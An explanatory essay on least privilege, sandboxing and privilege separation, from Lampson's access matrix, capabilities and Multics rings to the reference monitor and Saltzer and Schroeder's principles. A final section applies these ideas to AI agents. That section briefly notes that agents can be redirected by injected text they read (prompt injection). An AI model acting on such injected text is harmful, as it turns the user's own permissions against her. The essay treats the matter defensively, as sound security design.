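# Least privilege, sandboxing and privilege separation, from Lampson's protection model to AI agents

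## What it means to restrict a program

Restricting a program means limiting what it can do to the rest of the machine, including which files it can open, which other programs it can interfere with, and whether it can reach the network. Under the principle of least privilege, a program should hold only the permissions its job needs. Sandboxing and privilege separation are the two main ways to build software that follows this principle. These ideas grew out of work on shared computers in the 1960s and 1970s, and engineers have since built them into operating systems, web browsers, phones and cloud servers. More recently, engineers have begun applying them to AI agents, which are language models connected to software that acts on their output.

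Suppose a user downloads a tool for cropping and brightening photos. On a conventional desktop computer, the tool runs with her permissions, so it can open or delete any file she can, including those in the folder where her email is stored. It doesn't need that much access to edit photos. It has the access only because, for most purposes, the operating system sets a program's permissions according to which user started it, regardless of which program it is.

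### Processes and the kernel

A program on a disk is a file. When the user starts it, the operating system creates a process, which is a running instance of the program with its own region of memory and a record of the user it runs for. The kernel, the core of the operating system, shares out the processor, memory, disk and network among the processes. The photo tool's process cannot read the disk by itself, so it has to make a system call, which is a request that the kernel grants or refuses.

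The processor hardware stops a process from bypassing the kernel. It has at least two modes. In supervisor mode, according to Butler Lampson's *Protection* (1971), a program can run input and output instructions, set the registers that protect memory, and halt the machine. In user mode, the hardware blocks all of these operations. The kernel runs in supervisor mode, and everything else, including the photo tool, runs in user mode.

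*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, describes a minimal version of the scheme. The processor has a descriptor register that holds two numbers, a base and a bound. The base is the lowest memory address that the current program may use, and the bound sets how far beyond it the program may go. Hardware on the path to memory checks every address against the two numbers, so with a base of 40,000 and a bound of 10,000, a request for address 55,000 fails.

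The register would not restrict a program that could load its own values into it. The processor therefore also has a privileged state bit, and the register accepts new values only while the bit is on. The kernel (Saltzer and Schroeder call it the supervisor) runs with the bit on, and user programs run with it off. A user program can turn the bit on only through an instruction that also hands control to the kernel at a planned entry point, so the program's own code never runs with the bit on. Modern processors have far more elaborate memory tables, but a system call still follows this pattern.

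All of this keeps the photo tool from overwriting the kernel or reading the mail program's memory, but it doesn't protect the mail on the disk. When the tool makes an ordinary system call to open the mail folder, the kernel allows it because the process runs for a user who may open that folder.

### Objects, permissions and domains

An object is anything whose use the system controls. Lampson's examples include files, processes and terminals. A permission is the right to perform one kind of operation on one object. Saltzer and Schroeder, for example, distinguish permission to read something from permission to write to it. A program's privilege is all the permissions it holds at a given moment.

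A protection domain is a context that fixes what a running program may access, so that a program which changes domain changes its permissions. Supervisor mode and user mode are two domains, about the simplest case there is. Lampson also cites an IBM system, OS/360 MVT, that had one supervisor domain and up to 15 user domains, the limit coming from the four-bit keys in its memory hardware. (He set domains against objects in a table, the access matrix.)

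The problem is that the photo tool shares a domain with the user's mail program, her word processor and everything else she runs. Restricting it means giving it its own domain with far fewer permissions.

### Error and malice

Lampson gave the original purpose of protection as keeping one user's "malice or error" from harming other users. He observed that a community of friendly and infallible users could manage without it. A user could harm others by destroying or altering their data, copying it without permission, or degrading their service, for instance by filling the disk.

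Lampson then remarked that each of these reasons is just as strong if "user" is replaced by "program". The photo tool could harm its own user in each of these ways, by deleting her files, copying her mail or filling her disk. He drew two conclusions. First, if the protection system keeps the modules of a large program apart, an error in one cannot damage another, which makes the whole program easier to rely on. Second, a customer can buy the use of a program that she can call but not read. The system must then protect the seller from the customer as well as the customer from the program.

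Defending against malice takes stronger measures than defending against error. Saltzer and Schroeder noted that many commercial systems of 1975 had features for catching mistakes but could not stop a determined user from reading everything on the machine. They refused to call such features security. If the photo tool's own code displays a warning before deleting a folder, the warning will catch a programmer's mistake, but a programmer who meant to delete the folder would leave the warning out.

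An honest developer's mistake often lets an attacker misuse a program. The developers of GNOME, a desktop environment for Linux, had to deal with such a mistake in image-reading code. A flaw in the handling of WebP, a common image format, came to light in 2023 and allowed remote code execution, which means that an attacker could run his own code on the victim's machine (GNOME, 2025). If a photo tool has a flaw like this and the user opens a malicious picture, whoever made the picture can act through the tool with all of the user's permissions.

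### Policy, mechanism and the trusted computing base

A policy states what should be allowed, for example that the photo tool may read the pictures folder but may not access the mail. A mechanism, such as the kernel's check on each request to open a file, enforces the policy. Miller (1999), in lecture slides on operating systems, gives the usual reason for separating the two: one mechanism can support many policies, so the designers need not build any particular policy into the operating system. The user can then change the photo tool's permissions without anyone rewriting the kernel.

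The separation of policy from mechanism has limits, because the mechanism determines which policies anyone can express. In Windows, for example, a single device-wide setting used to control access to the camera, microphone and location for all traditional desktop programs, according to the release notes reproduced in Windows Central's *Microsoft is finally updating one of Windows 11's oldest dialog boxes*. A user could not allow the camera for video calls and deny it to a photo tool. Microsoft has been testing a separate setting for each program, and *Windows 11 gets a welcome privacy upgrade* (Huculak, 2026) reported on 30 October that the new controls had reached the Beta channel.

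Those controls cover the camera, the microphone and location. Microsoft's *Strengthening Windows trust and security through User Transparency and Consent* (2026) describes a further plan for Windows to prompt the user, much as a phone does, when a program tries to access sensitive resources, including files. The company intends to introduce this in phases.

A mechanism must also identify which program is making a request, because a rule about the photo tool is of little use if the system cannot recognize the photo tool's requests. According to the notes in Windows Central, programs that rely on shared system components may appear under an unexpected name, and some will appear as "Unsigned" because Windows cannot verify the publisher.

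The trusted computing base consists of all the parts of a system that must work correctly for its security policy to hold. The definition in *trusted computing base (TCB)*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), includes hardware and firmware as well as software. "Trusted" here means that the policy depends on a part, whether or not that part is well made. For the policy on the photo tool, the trusted computing base includes the processor, the kernel and the code that stores the user's choices. If the kernel has a bug, the policy may fail. The photo tool should be outside the trusted computing base, so that the policy holds however badly the tool behaves. On the conventional desktop it is in effect inside, because nothing prevents the tool from accessing the mail and the mail stays private only if the tool doesn't access it.

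### Least privilege, sandboxes and privilege separation

Least privilege, as Saltzer and Schroeder define it, means that every program and every user should operate "using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The photo tool's job is to read the picture that the user opens and to save an edited copy, so it would have only the permissions needed for that. It could not access mail, delete other files or, unless it has some online feature, use the network.

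A sandbox is an enforced boundary that limits what a running program can access, whatever the program tries to do. If the photo tool contains code to copy the mail folder, that code will still run inside a sandbox, but its request to open the folder will fail. The sandbox doesn't remove the tool's malicious code or fix its bugs. The tool can still damage the photo it has open, because it must be able to edit that photo.

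Privilege separation means splitting a program into parts so that only a small part holds the dangerous permissions. In a photo tool, the decoder, which turns the bytes of a picture file into pixels, is the obvious part to separate. Decoders interpret files in complicated formats from unknown sources, and GNOME calls libraries of this kind "notorious" for memory errors. The code that displays a window and saves files is much less exposed, but it needs more permissions.

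GNOME's default image viewer, Loupe, has this structure. It uses a library, glycin, which starts a separate process to decode each image file. According to the glycin project's documentation, the standard arrangement on Linux works as follows:

- The main program opens the picture and streams its contents to the decoder, which therefore need not be able to open the user's files itself.
- The decoder can see only the parts of the file system that it needs, and can only read them. It has no direct access to the network.
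- The kernel caps the decoder's memory and accepts only system calls on a fixed list.
- The decoder passes the finished pixels back through a block of shared memory, and the main program displays them.

An attacker who takes over the decoder with a malicious picture can send back the wrong pixels or crash the decoder, but a crash leaves the viewer running. He cannot read the mail from the decoder unless he finds a second flaw, in the sandbox or the kernel.

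Each decoder here runs in a sandbox, so the design combines sandboxing with privilege separation, but the two protect against different things. A single sandbox around the whole viewer would keep a malicious picture away from the mail, but not from the other photos that the viewer can open. For this reason, GNOME argues for stricter sandboxes around decoders even when the application is already sandboxed, because the application may have access to a lot of data or the user may open sensitive files in it. Privilege separation has a different limit. The developers of a program decide how to divide it, so the division guards against their errors but does little against their malice, and a user who distrusts the photo tool's author needs restrictions that someone else has set.

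The glycin project also shows how a program's task limits how tightly it can be restricted. SVG pictures can refer to other image files next to them, so the library gives its SVG decoder access to the whole directory that holds the picture. This is more access than a JPEG decoder gets, but such references would be hard to support without it.

### A component without fixed code

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes a probability for each possible next fragment of text. Software then picks a fragment, usually at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process. An agent is a language model run in a loop in which it can call tools. In a tool call, the model makes a structured request for an action, such as sending an email, and ordinary software carries it out. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu,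 Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find mentions of an event in her recent email, summarise what happened and save the summary to a file. The agent might call tools to search the mail, retrieve messages and write to the disk.

Suppose the user replaces her photo tool with an agent and asks it to pick the best pictures from a trip and email them to her sister. This task requires access to her photos, her sister's address and permission to send mail, some of which a sensible policy would have denied to the photo tool. An hour later she asks the agent to free up disk space, which requires permission to delete files.

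Policies for ordinary programs depend on the program staying the same. Christodorescu and colleagues point to Android, where a developer builds an app for a fixed set of tasks and chooses its permissions to match, and an analyst can inspect the code to see whether the app needs them. An agent has no such code to inspect. It decides what to do as it runs, the same prompt can produce different outputs, and text it reads along the way can redirect it (an attack known as prompt injection).

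How much this matters depends on whether the model enforces the restrictions or is subject to them. A model that decides which requests to refuse is part of the trusted computing base. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a guard that denies 99% of unauthorised requests, which leaves an attacker free to search for the other 1%. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, Nvidia and several universities, argues for keeping the model outside the trusted computing base and treating it as an operating system treats a process, as something that might request anything. A kernel that refuses access to the mail folder does so whether the request came from compiled code or from a model's randomly sampled output.

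This preserves the mechanism but doesn't settle the policy. A person or program still has to decide which permissions a request like "free up some disk space" requires, and the position paper concedes that enforcing a policy does not establish that it captures what the user meant. It is also unclear whether rules made for fixed code still work for a component that draws its next action from a probability distribution.

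## Protection domains and the access matrix, 1966–1972

Time-sharing made protection much harder because it let many people use one computer at once from separate terminals. American Airlines' SABRE system connected ticket agents in scattered offices to one central file of passenger records, and MIT's Project MAC ran many researchers' programs side by side. In *Programming Semantics for Multiprogrammed Computations* (1966), Dennis and Van Horn of MIT wrote that in systems like these, different people's computations shared memory and processors, so the system had to keep them from interfering with each other. But people also wanted to use each other's routines, and separate computations often needed the same data.

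Supervisor mode and user mode don't help much with sharing. A researcher who wants to let one colleague run her statistics program but not change it needs finer distinctions.

### Capability lists

Dennis and Van Horn proposed that each computation run within a "sphere of protection", their name for a protection domain. A list of capabilities, or C-list, defined the sphere. Each capability pointed to one object and recorded what the computation could do with it. For a segment, a named block of memory that could also serve as a file, a capability might permit only execution, only reading, or some combination of reading, writing and execution. It also recorded whether the computation owned the segment and so could delete it or give others access.

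A program referred to an object by the position of its capability in the list. Suppose that entry 3 permits reading a table of prices but not writing to it. When the program tries to read word 20 of segment 3, the system finds entry 3, checks that it permits reading and follows the pointer to the table. An attempt to write to the same word fails. The program can put any number in the request, but the number only selects an entry from the program's own list, so the program cannot even name an object outside its sphere.

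The word "capability" dates from Dennis and Van Horn's paper, according to *Early Capability Architectures*, a history of the first machines to use the idea. The first system to include their operations ran at MIT on a modified PDP-1 minicomputer with five typewriter terminals, and students used it until the mid-1970s.

Debugging was a major reason for the design, since a faulty routine could destroy the files of the programmer testing it. In Dennis and Van Horn's scheme, her debugging program creates an "inferior" sphere and grants it only the capabilities the test requires. The debugger can grant a weaker version of a capability, such as permission to execute a segment but not read it, and cannot grant anything it does not hold. If the routine tries to use a capability missing from its list, the kernel suspends it and starts a process in the debugger's sphere to handle the error. The debugger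 can then inspect the suspended routine, remove capabilities from its list or let it continue.

Some routines need more permissions than the programs that call them. Suppose two ticket agents' programs both use a routine that updates the seat records. The routine must be able to write to the records, but the agents' programs should not be able to write to them directly. The programs also should not be able to start the routine at an arbitrary instruction, because jumping into the middle of it could corrupt the records. Dennis and Van Horn solved this with an entry capability, which lists the places where a caller may start the routine. When a program uses an entry capability, the kernel suspends the program and starts a new process with the routine's own C-list. The kernel adds two capabilities to that list, one that the caller chose to pass and one that lets the routine resume the caller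 when it finishes.

### Gates and mutual suspicion

In *Dynamic protection structures* (1969), Lampson examined how a program obtains permissions and passes them on. The paper came out of work on the operating system for the Berkeley Computer Corporation's Model I, a machine meant for up to 500 time-sharing users. Each process on the Model I needed its own page of system data, while domains used few resources. Dennis and Van Horn had started a new process for each protected call, but Lampson let one process move among about a dozen domains, and its permissions changed as it moved.

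Lampson allowed a process to enter another domain only through a gate, a capability that fixes where the process starts executing in that domain, as Dennis and Van Horn's entry capability does. The kernel saves the caller's domain and location on its own stack, and the called routine returns by calling the kernel, which restores the top entry. Lampson considered giving the routine a second gate for the return, but rejected this because the routine could keep the gate and use it later to return unexpectedly.

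His main example involves two competitors, U and V. U's program generates electrical circuits that need to be analysed, and V sells an analysis program. V does not want U to copy it. U does not want V's program to read more of the circuit designs than the analysis needs, or to look through U's files, which might reveal even more about U's work. V's program may also need V's files to fetch data and keep accounts, and U's program must not have access to them.

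Lampson proposed that the system install V's program in a new domain and give U's program only a gate into it. U's program passes the data for one circuit through the gate and gets the results back. Each domain has capabilities that the other lacks, so neither contains the other. Lampson wanted domains to support any relationship "from complete trust to bitter mutual suspicion". A debugger, for example, needs access to everything in the program it is testing, but the program must have no access to the debugger.

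### The message system

Two years later, in *Protection*, Lampson looked for a model general enough to describe almost all existing protection schemes. He began with an imaginary system of processes that share nothing and interact only by sending messages. Each process is a domain because it has sole access to its own memory and files, as if it were a separate computer.

The system puts the sender's number at the front of every message. If process 6389 sends the numbers 31, 45 and 9, the recipient gets 6389, 31, 45 and 9. The sender cannot change the 6389, so the recipient can decide what to do based on who is asking. Process numbers need not be secret, and Lampson suggested that one user could shout a process's number across the room to another. Anyone who overheard it could recognize messages from that process but could not send messages under its number.

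This is enough for two programs to call each other safely even if neither trusts the other. To call process B, process A sends a message with the input and waits for a reply. B's own code determines where it receives the message, so A cannot start B at the wrong place. A ignores anything B sends when A is not waiting for a reply. To guard against B never answering, A can first arrange for a reliable system process, C, to send A a message after a set time. If C's message arrives before B's, A can detect that something has gone wrong.

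Because B is an ordinary program, it can enforce any rule that someone can write as code. Lampson asked readers, as an exercise, to design a grading program that gives each student's program at most three tries. The grader could count the attempts from each sender's number and ignore a fourth. The student's program cannot change the count, because it is in the grader's memory, and cannot pose as another process. The teacher would still have to stop students from starting new processes to get more tries.

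Lampson identified two flaws in the message system. First, a runaway process cannot damage other processes, but it can keep wasting the machine's time because nobody can destroy it or force it to do anything. Second, sharing takes elaborate arrangements. A user who wants to share data with friends has to find out their process numbers, write a program that recognises those numbers, and agree with the friends on what each message means.

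### The access matrix

Lampson's "object system" addresses both flaws by storing permissions as data that the system checks. It has a set of objects X, a set of domains D and an access matrix A. The matrix has a row for each domain and a column for each object, and the cell A[i, j] contains domain i's permissions for object j, which Lampson called "access attributes". Domains are also objects, so they have columns as well as rows, and the matrix can record which domain may stop or change another.

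Each permission in a cell may also carry a copy flag, which lets the domain pass that permission on. The table below shows Lampson's example, except for a second file. "Copy" marks a permission whose copy flag is set.

| | Domain 1 | Domain 2 | Domain 3 | File 1 | Process 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain 1 | owner (copy), control | owner (copy), control | call (copy) | owner (copy), read (copy), write (copy) | |
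| Domain 2 | | | call | read (copy) | wakeup |
| Domain 3 | | | owner, control | read | |

Three rules determine how a domain d₁ may change what another domain d₂ can do with an object x:

- Removing: d₁ can remove any permission from A[d₂, x] if d₁ has "control" of d₂.
- Copying: d₁ can copy a permission from its own cell for x into A[d₂, x] if that permission has the copy flag. It chooses whether the new copy has the flag too.
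- Adding: d₁ can add any permission to A[d₂, x], with or without the flag, if d₁ has "owner" access to x.

For example, domain 2 can read file 1 but not write to it. Domain 1's "write" permission for the file has the copy flag, so domain 1 may copy "write" into domain 2's cell. If it does so without setting the flag on the new copy, domain 2 can write to the file but cannot pass that permission on to other domains.

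Suppose the system creates a domain 4 with an empty row. Domain 3 can read file 1, but its "read" permission has no copy flag, so the system refuses to let it copy "read" to domain 4. Domain 2 could make the same transfer, because its "read" permission has the flag. Domain 2 could also give domain 3 a new copy of "read" with the flag set, and domain 3 could then pass the permission on too. When many domains make such transfers, it becomes hard to predict where a permission might end up.

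Lampson introduced the flag so that a buggy program in a subordinate domain could not give away access that its superior meant to limit. The flag restricts only the transfer of the permission, so domain 3 can still read file 1 and send the contents to domain 4 if the two can communicate.

Under the three rules, a domain that owns an object cannot always withdraw the permissions it has granted for it. Domain 1 has "control" of domain 2, so it can remove any permission from domain 2's row. But it has no control of domain 3, so it cannot withdraw the permission it gave domain 3 to read file 1, even though it owns the file. Lampson called it an unresolved issue whether an owner should have this power, and noted that most systems allowed it. For those systems, he offered a fourth rule that lets an object's owner remove another domain's permissions for it unless that domain has "protected" access.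 The exception is useful in debugging, because without it a program under test that owned a file could cut off the debugger's access to the file.

Lampson also noticed that under these rules a superior cannot stop others from giving a subordinate access. A teacher might run a student's program in a domain that she controls and give it no access to the answers. If a friend's domain owns a file of answers, the friend can add "read" to the student's row without the teacher's consent. He suggested requiring the giver to have an "augment" permission for the receiving domain. The friend would not have this permission unless someone had granted it.

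The program that manages each kind of object interprets permissions such as "read" and "write", so the protection system does not need to. When a user creates a file, the file-handling program requests a new object number from the system and becomes that number's owner. It records where the file is on the disk and gives the user "owner" access. When a domain later tries to read the file, the file handler checks the matrix and refuses if the cell for that domain and file does not contain "read". Another program could define a new kind of object, such as a bank account with "deposit" and "withdraw" permissions, and use the same matrix to protect it.

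### Storing the matrix by row or by column

Most cells of the matrix are empty, because most programs need no access to most objects. A system with 1,000 domains and 100,000 objects would have 100 million cells. A single table of only the filled cells would be smaller, but Lampson thought it usually impractical. A public file would need an entry for every domain, and the table might be too large to keep in fast memory even though the system needs only a small part of it at any moment.

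One alternative is to store each row with its domain, as a list of objects and the domain's permissions for them. Each entry is a capability, so the row is a capability list like Dennis and Van Horn's. Lampson called it the domain's "column", but this must be a slip, since he had just defined the rows as domains. *Operating System Concepts with Java* (Silberschatz, Galvin and Gagne, 2009) identifies capability lists with rows. The other alternative is to store each column with its object, as an access control list that records who may do what to it. Lampson traced this approach to CTSS, an early time-sharing system that identified people by their login names.

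Both forms can store the same matrix, but they differ in how much work common operations take. Checking a capability is quick because a domain that presents one has already shown that it may use the object, so the system only has to confirm that the capability includes the right permission. With an access control list, the system must identify who is asking and search for a matching entry. Lampson expected this to take more work and noted that many systems combined the two. These systems checked the list once, when a program opened a file, and gave the program a capability for later reads and writes.

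Capabilities make delegation easy when one running program calls another, because the caller can pass a capability along with the rest of the input. Delegation between people is awkward because a capability has to stay inside the system's protected storage. As Lampson remarked in 1969, nobody can send one by letter, "even a registered letter". He worked out a procedure in which each user has a transfer directory that others can write to but only its owner can read. To share a file with Smith, Jones puts a capability for the file in Smith's transfer directory, and Smith later moves the capability to his private directory. With an access control list, Jones only has to add Smith's name to the file's list.

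However, a list of users' names cannot give different permissions to different domains working for the same user, a serious drawback that Lampson saw in CTSS. If Smith's name is on the list, every program Smith runs gets the same access, as the photo tool does on a conventional desktop. Lampson's remedy was the access key, an unforgeable capability that serves only as identification. A file's list can name keys instead of people, and the system can give each of Smith's programs a different key. Keys also shorten the lists, since a group of users can hold one key.

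A file's access control list shows who can read the file, while a system that stores only capabilities would have to search every domain's list to find out. Someone trying to restrict a program usually cares more about what the program can do, and an administrator can find all of that in the program's capability list. With only access control lists, the administrator might have to check the list of every object on the machine.

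Access control lists make revocation simpler. Miller points out that deleting an entry takes effect at once if the system checks the list at each access. To revoke a capability, the system must first find it. This may not be difficult if the operating system keeps all the capability lists, but if processes hold their own capabilities, the system may have to make the object stop accepting them, which Miller compares to changing a lock. Systems usually compromise by checking the access control list only when a program opens a file, which weakens this advantage. A program that already has the file open holds a capability, and deleting its user's name from the list does not by itself remove that capability.

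### Protection rings

Multics, a time-sharing system that MIT built with Honeywell and, until 1969, Bell Telephone Laboratories, used a more restricted arrangement of domains. Schroeder and Saltzer described a new processor for it in *A Hardware Architecture for Implementing Protection Rings* (1972). They judged that devising fully general domains that were also cheap and simple was still "a difficult research problem". Multics gave each process eight domains, called rings and numbered from 0 to 7. A process's permissions in each ring included all its permissions in every higher-numbered ring.

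This ordering lets the processor check permissions by comparing numbers. Multics used an access control list to decide whether a user's process could add a segment to its memory. The processor then checked each attempt to use the segment against limits stored with the segment's address. For example, if a process may write to a segment from rings 0 to 3 and read it from rings 0 to 5, code running in ring 4 can read the segment but not change it. A process could move outward to a higher-numbered ring freely, since it could only lose permissions, but it could move inward only by calling a gate.

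The supervisor's basic operations, such as access control and input/output, ran in ring 0, and the rest of the supervisor, including accounting, ran in ring 1. Ordinary user programs ran in ring 4. Rings 2 and 3 were for protected programs that users wrote, such as one that logs every query to a sensitive database. A user could run an untested or borrowed program in ring 5, where it could access only the segments she made available there. Programs in rings 6 and 7 could not call the supervisor directly. Schroeder and Saltzer suggested running students' programs in ring 6 and the program that graded them in ring 4.

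Code in an inner ring has to handle its callers' arguments carefully. Suppose a program in ring 4 calls a supervisor routine in ring 1 and passes it the address of a segment that only rings 0 and 1 may read. The routine is allowed to read the segment, so it might do so on the caller's behalf. To prevent this, the processor records the caller's ring along with the address and checks the access as if it came from ring 4, so the read fails. This protects against one case of what later writers called the confused deputy, a program tricked into using its own permissions for someone who lacks them.

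The overhead of crossing between rings affected how much code ran with high privilege. In the first version of Multics, software handled each crossing, and the designers used only two supervisor rings and one user ring. For a while they merged the two supervisor rings. Schroeder and Saltzer gave the example of the code that controlled typewriter terminals. Only two of its functions needed protection: copying data in and out of shared buffers, and starting the input or output operation. But these were mixed with the code for converting characters and operating the typewriters, and all of it ran in the innermost ring. The new processor made a call to an inner ring no more complicated than an ordinary call, which removed one reason to keep so much code there.

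Faster hardware could not remove a limit that comes from the nesting of the rings. To keep U's circuit program from reading V's analysis program, the system must run V's program in a lower-numbered ring. But V's program then has every permission that U's program has, including access to the circuit designs. Swapping the rings exposes V's program to U's, and putting both in one ring gives them the same permissions. No choice of ring numbers works, because each program needs a permission that the other must not have, and the lower-numbered of any two rings includes all the permissions of the higher.

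Schroeder and Saltzer acknowledged that rings do not provide for "mutually suspicious programs" within a single process. They accepted this limit because nested rings made the system easier to understand and needed very little extra hardware. Two users who distrusted each other could in principle run their programs in separate processes, as in Lampson's message system, but they would then need to agree on how the processes communicate, and one user's program could no longer call the other's as an ordinary subroutine.

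## Least privilege as a design principle, 1972–1975

An access matrix can record any assignment of permissions, including a careless one. Designers still have to decide how to stop programs from bypassing the checks and how many permissions each program should have. A 1972 study for the US Air Force dealt mainly with making the checks impossible to bypass. Over the next three years, two of the designers of Multics turned their experience into general advice, including the principle of least privilege.

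### The reference monitor

The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, even if some had no clearance and the machine held Top Secret files. Because nobody trusted existing systems to keep such users apart, the Air Force either cleared every user for the most secret information on a machine or bought separate computers. It convened a panel of ten specialists, whose conclusions appear in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972). The panel thought its plan might cut the cost of running computers with classified data by 20 to 40 percent.

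The panel worried most about the malicious user, who has a legitimate account and writes programs to attack the operating system from inside. Commercial designers had built their checks to contain accidents. Testers known as tiger teams had tried to break into several systems, and every team the panel knew of had succeeded. But the panel did not want to certify systems by tiger team, since failing to find a flaw would not show that a system was secure.

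Anderson proposed to build systems around a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use an object against a list of what the program's user may do. The idea came from Lampson's work and from a 1972 paper by Graham and Denning. The mechanism had to meet three requirements:

- It must be tamper-proof, because a program that could alter it could turn off the checks.
- It must always be invoked. If the system suspends the checks for some programs, those programs become part of the security mechanism and must themselves be tamper-proof and small enough to verify.
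- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody can know that it works correctly in every case.

Anderson applied these requirements to GCOS III, an operating system for a Honeywell computer. The hardware checked each address a user's program requested, but the program needed the operating system for input and output, and most of GCOS III ran with the address checks suspended. If GCOS III itself counted as the monitor because it did its own checking, then the monitor contained 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely. Testers had also broken into GCOS III repeatedly, so it was not tamper-proof either. Anderson thought similar criticisms applied to every other commercial system.

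Part of his remedy was to restrict the operating system itself, so that it had only a user's permissions when carrying out that user's request. Hardware like that of Multics could enforce this on most of the operating system, leaving a much smaller part for people to verify.

The reference monitor works only if the system has correctly identified each user, the hardware works, and nobody has tampered with the machine or its communication lines. A programmer could also hide a trap door in the monitor's code, so the panel wanted only people with full clearance to write it. Even a perfect monitor enforces whatever permissions are in the access matrix, however broad they are.

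### From Multics to a list of principles

Saltzer (1974), in *Protection and the Control of Information Sharing in Multics*, described the state of Multics in the summer of 1973 and listed five design principles:

1. Base protection on permission rather than exclusion.
2. Check every access against current permissions.
3. Do not rely on keeping the design secret.
4. Give each program and each privileged user the least privilege that the job requires.
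5. Make the protection mechanisms natural and easy to use.

He admitted that the team had put these principles into words only during the project. The list was still changing. In an August 1973 draft, *Protection and Control of Information Sharing in Multics*, he had included two more: understand the system's protection objectives, and keep the design small and simple. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder restored the simplicity principle and added separation of privilege and least common mechanism, for a total of eight.

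Saltzer and Schroeder offered their design principles because nobody had a complete method for building a large general-purpose system without security flaws. They expected the principles to make flaws fewer and less serious.

### What least privilege is for

Saltzer and Schroeder claimed three benefits for least privilege.

The main benefit is that it limits the damage from an accident or error, such as a bug in the photo tool.

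Least privilege also reduces the number of ways privileged programs can interact. Suppose ten programs can write to the password file. Any two of them might interfere with each other, so a designer must consider 45 pairs. If only two of the programs need to write to the file, removing the permission from the other eight leaves one pair.

The third benefit is that there are fewer programs to audit. If only two programs can change the password file, instead of ten, an investigator looking into a suspicious change has to examine only those two.

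The emphasis had changed since 1974, when Saltzer said the principle's purpose was to reduce interactions and mentioned accidents afterwards. None of these benefits removes a flaw from a program, and the programmer Daniel Bernstein later objected to the principle for this reason.

Saltzer and Schroeder also remarked that if a mechanism can provide "firewalls", least privilege gives a reason for where to put them. A firewall in a building stops a fire from spreading between rooms, and the boundary of a protection domain can do the same for errors. Multics had eight rings, but its designers still had to decide which code belonged in each. Under least privilege, a boundary belongs wherever two pieces of code need different permissions, such as an image decoder and the program that saves pictures.

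The Multics team also applied the principle inside the supervisor. They set the hardware to prevent supervisor code from overwriting procedures or executing data. A supervisor routine that used a wrong address therefore tended to cause an immediate protection violation, and the programmers could fix the error before delivering the system.

### The other principles

*Economy of mechanism* means keeping the design as simple and small as possible. A flaw that opens an unwanted path to a file won't show up in normal use, because ordinary users don't try such paths. Someone has to find it by inspecting the code line by line, which is practical only if the code is short. The reference monitor has a size limit for the same reason.

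*Open design* means that security should depend on keys or passwords, which are easier to protect, rather than on attackers' ignorance of the mechanism. Many reviewers can then examine the mechanism without weakening security. Saltzer and Schroeder also thought it unrealistic to try to keep a widely distributed system secret.

*Fail-safe defaults* means that a program or user has no access unless a rule grants it. Saltzer and Schroeder credited the idea to E. Glaser, who suggested it in 1965 and later chaired the Air Force panel. If a company lists the people who may read a file and a clerk accidentally omits an employee, the employee will soon complain. If the company instead lists the people who may not read the file and the clerk omits someone who has just been dismissed, that person can still read it, and perhaps nobody will notice.

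Multics broke this rule in one respect, by allowing an access control list to admit everyone on a project except one named person. Saltzer acknowledged the violation. Without it, the file's owner would have had to list every other member of the project.

*Complete mediation* means that the system checks every access to every object. Like Anderson's requirement that the monitor always be invoked, it covers unusual periods such as startup, crash recovery and maintenance. The system must also reliably identify the source of each request. If it stores the result of an earlier check, it must update that result when the permissions change. Multics kept such results in the tables that its processor used. When someone changed an access control list, the system immediately updated every table entry derived from it.

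*Least common mechanism* means minimising the machinery that several users share and all depend on. Shared machinery, especially if it contains variables that several users' programs can affect, may carry information from one user to another. It must also satisfy every user's security needs, which is harder than satisfying one user's. If a new function could go either in the supervisor or in a library that each user runs as part of his own program, Saltzer and Schroeder recommended the library, because a user who distrusts it can replace it or do without it.

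*Psychological acceptability* means that protection should be easy enough for people to use correctly as a matter of routine, and that its controls should match the way users think about what they want to protect. Saltzer considered Multics weak here. A user creating a file was supposed to decide who could use it and how, whether the system could print it or back it up, and whether it belonged to a protected subsystem. She also had to check who could change the directories above it, since they could give themselves access. A graduate student wrote a program that listed everyone with this power over a given file, information that an owner would want but that no single access control list contained.

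### Two keys, or two parts of a program

The remaining principle, *separation of privilege*, is easy to confuse with privilege separation. Saltzer and Schroeder meant that a mechanism requiring two keys is more robust than one requiring a single key. They credited R. Needham with making this observation in 1973. Different people or programs can hold the keys, so no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open the lock. Their examples were a bank's safe-deposit box and a nuclear weapon that fires only if two people give the correct command.

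Privilege separation, as in GNOME's image viewer, gives the parts of one program different permissions but does not require two parts to approve an action. An attacker who takes over the viewer's main program can open the user's files without involving the image decoder.

A company could apply privilege separation to its payment software by running the code that reads invoices in a process that cannot send money. It could also apply separation of privilege by requiring both a clerk and a manager to approve each payment.

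### Measuring excess privilege

Let G be the set of permissions granted to a program and N the set its task needs. The excess privilege is G − N, the permissions in G but not in N. Least privilege requires this set to be empty. The program needs everything in N to complete its task, so the ideal is G = N.

A program that prints one file needs permission to read that file and to use the printer, so N has two members. In this example, the user has 1,000 files, divided equally among 20 directories, and each grant of access to a file includes both reading and writing. Over a year she prints 200 different files from eight of the directories. The table compares three ways of granting access. The last column leaves out the single grant for the printer.

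| Program's access | Permissions in G | Excess, G − N | Grants of file access in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole account | 2,001 | 1,999 | 1 |
| One directory | 101 | 99 | 8 or more |
| One file | 3 | 1 | 200 |

Granting access to one file at a time removes nearly all of the excess. The only unnecessary permission left is to write to the file, and a system that grants reading and writing separately, as Multics did, can remove that too. But the user now has to make 200 decisions instead of one, and withdraw each grant after printing. If she never does, by the end of the year the program will have access to 200 files, four times as many as in a single directory.

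The count is only a rough measure of risk, because it gives a shopping list the same weight as a file of passwords.

Multics had this problem with the process that printed files. An operator ran the process, and access control lists applied to it as they did to ordinary users. A user could prevent it from printing a file by leaving it off the file's list. However, the default list for new files usually included the printing process, so it could read a file unless someone had deliberately excluded it. This saved users a decision for each file but gave the process far more access than it needed.

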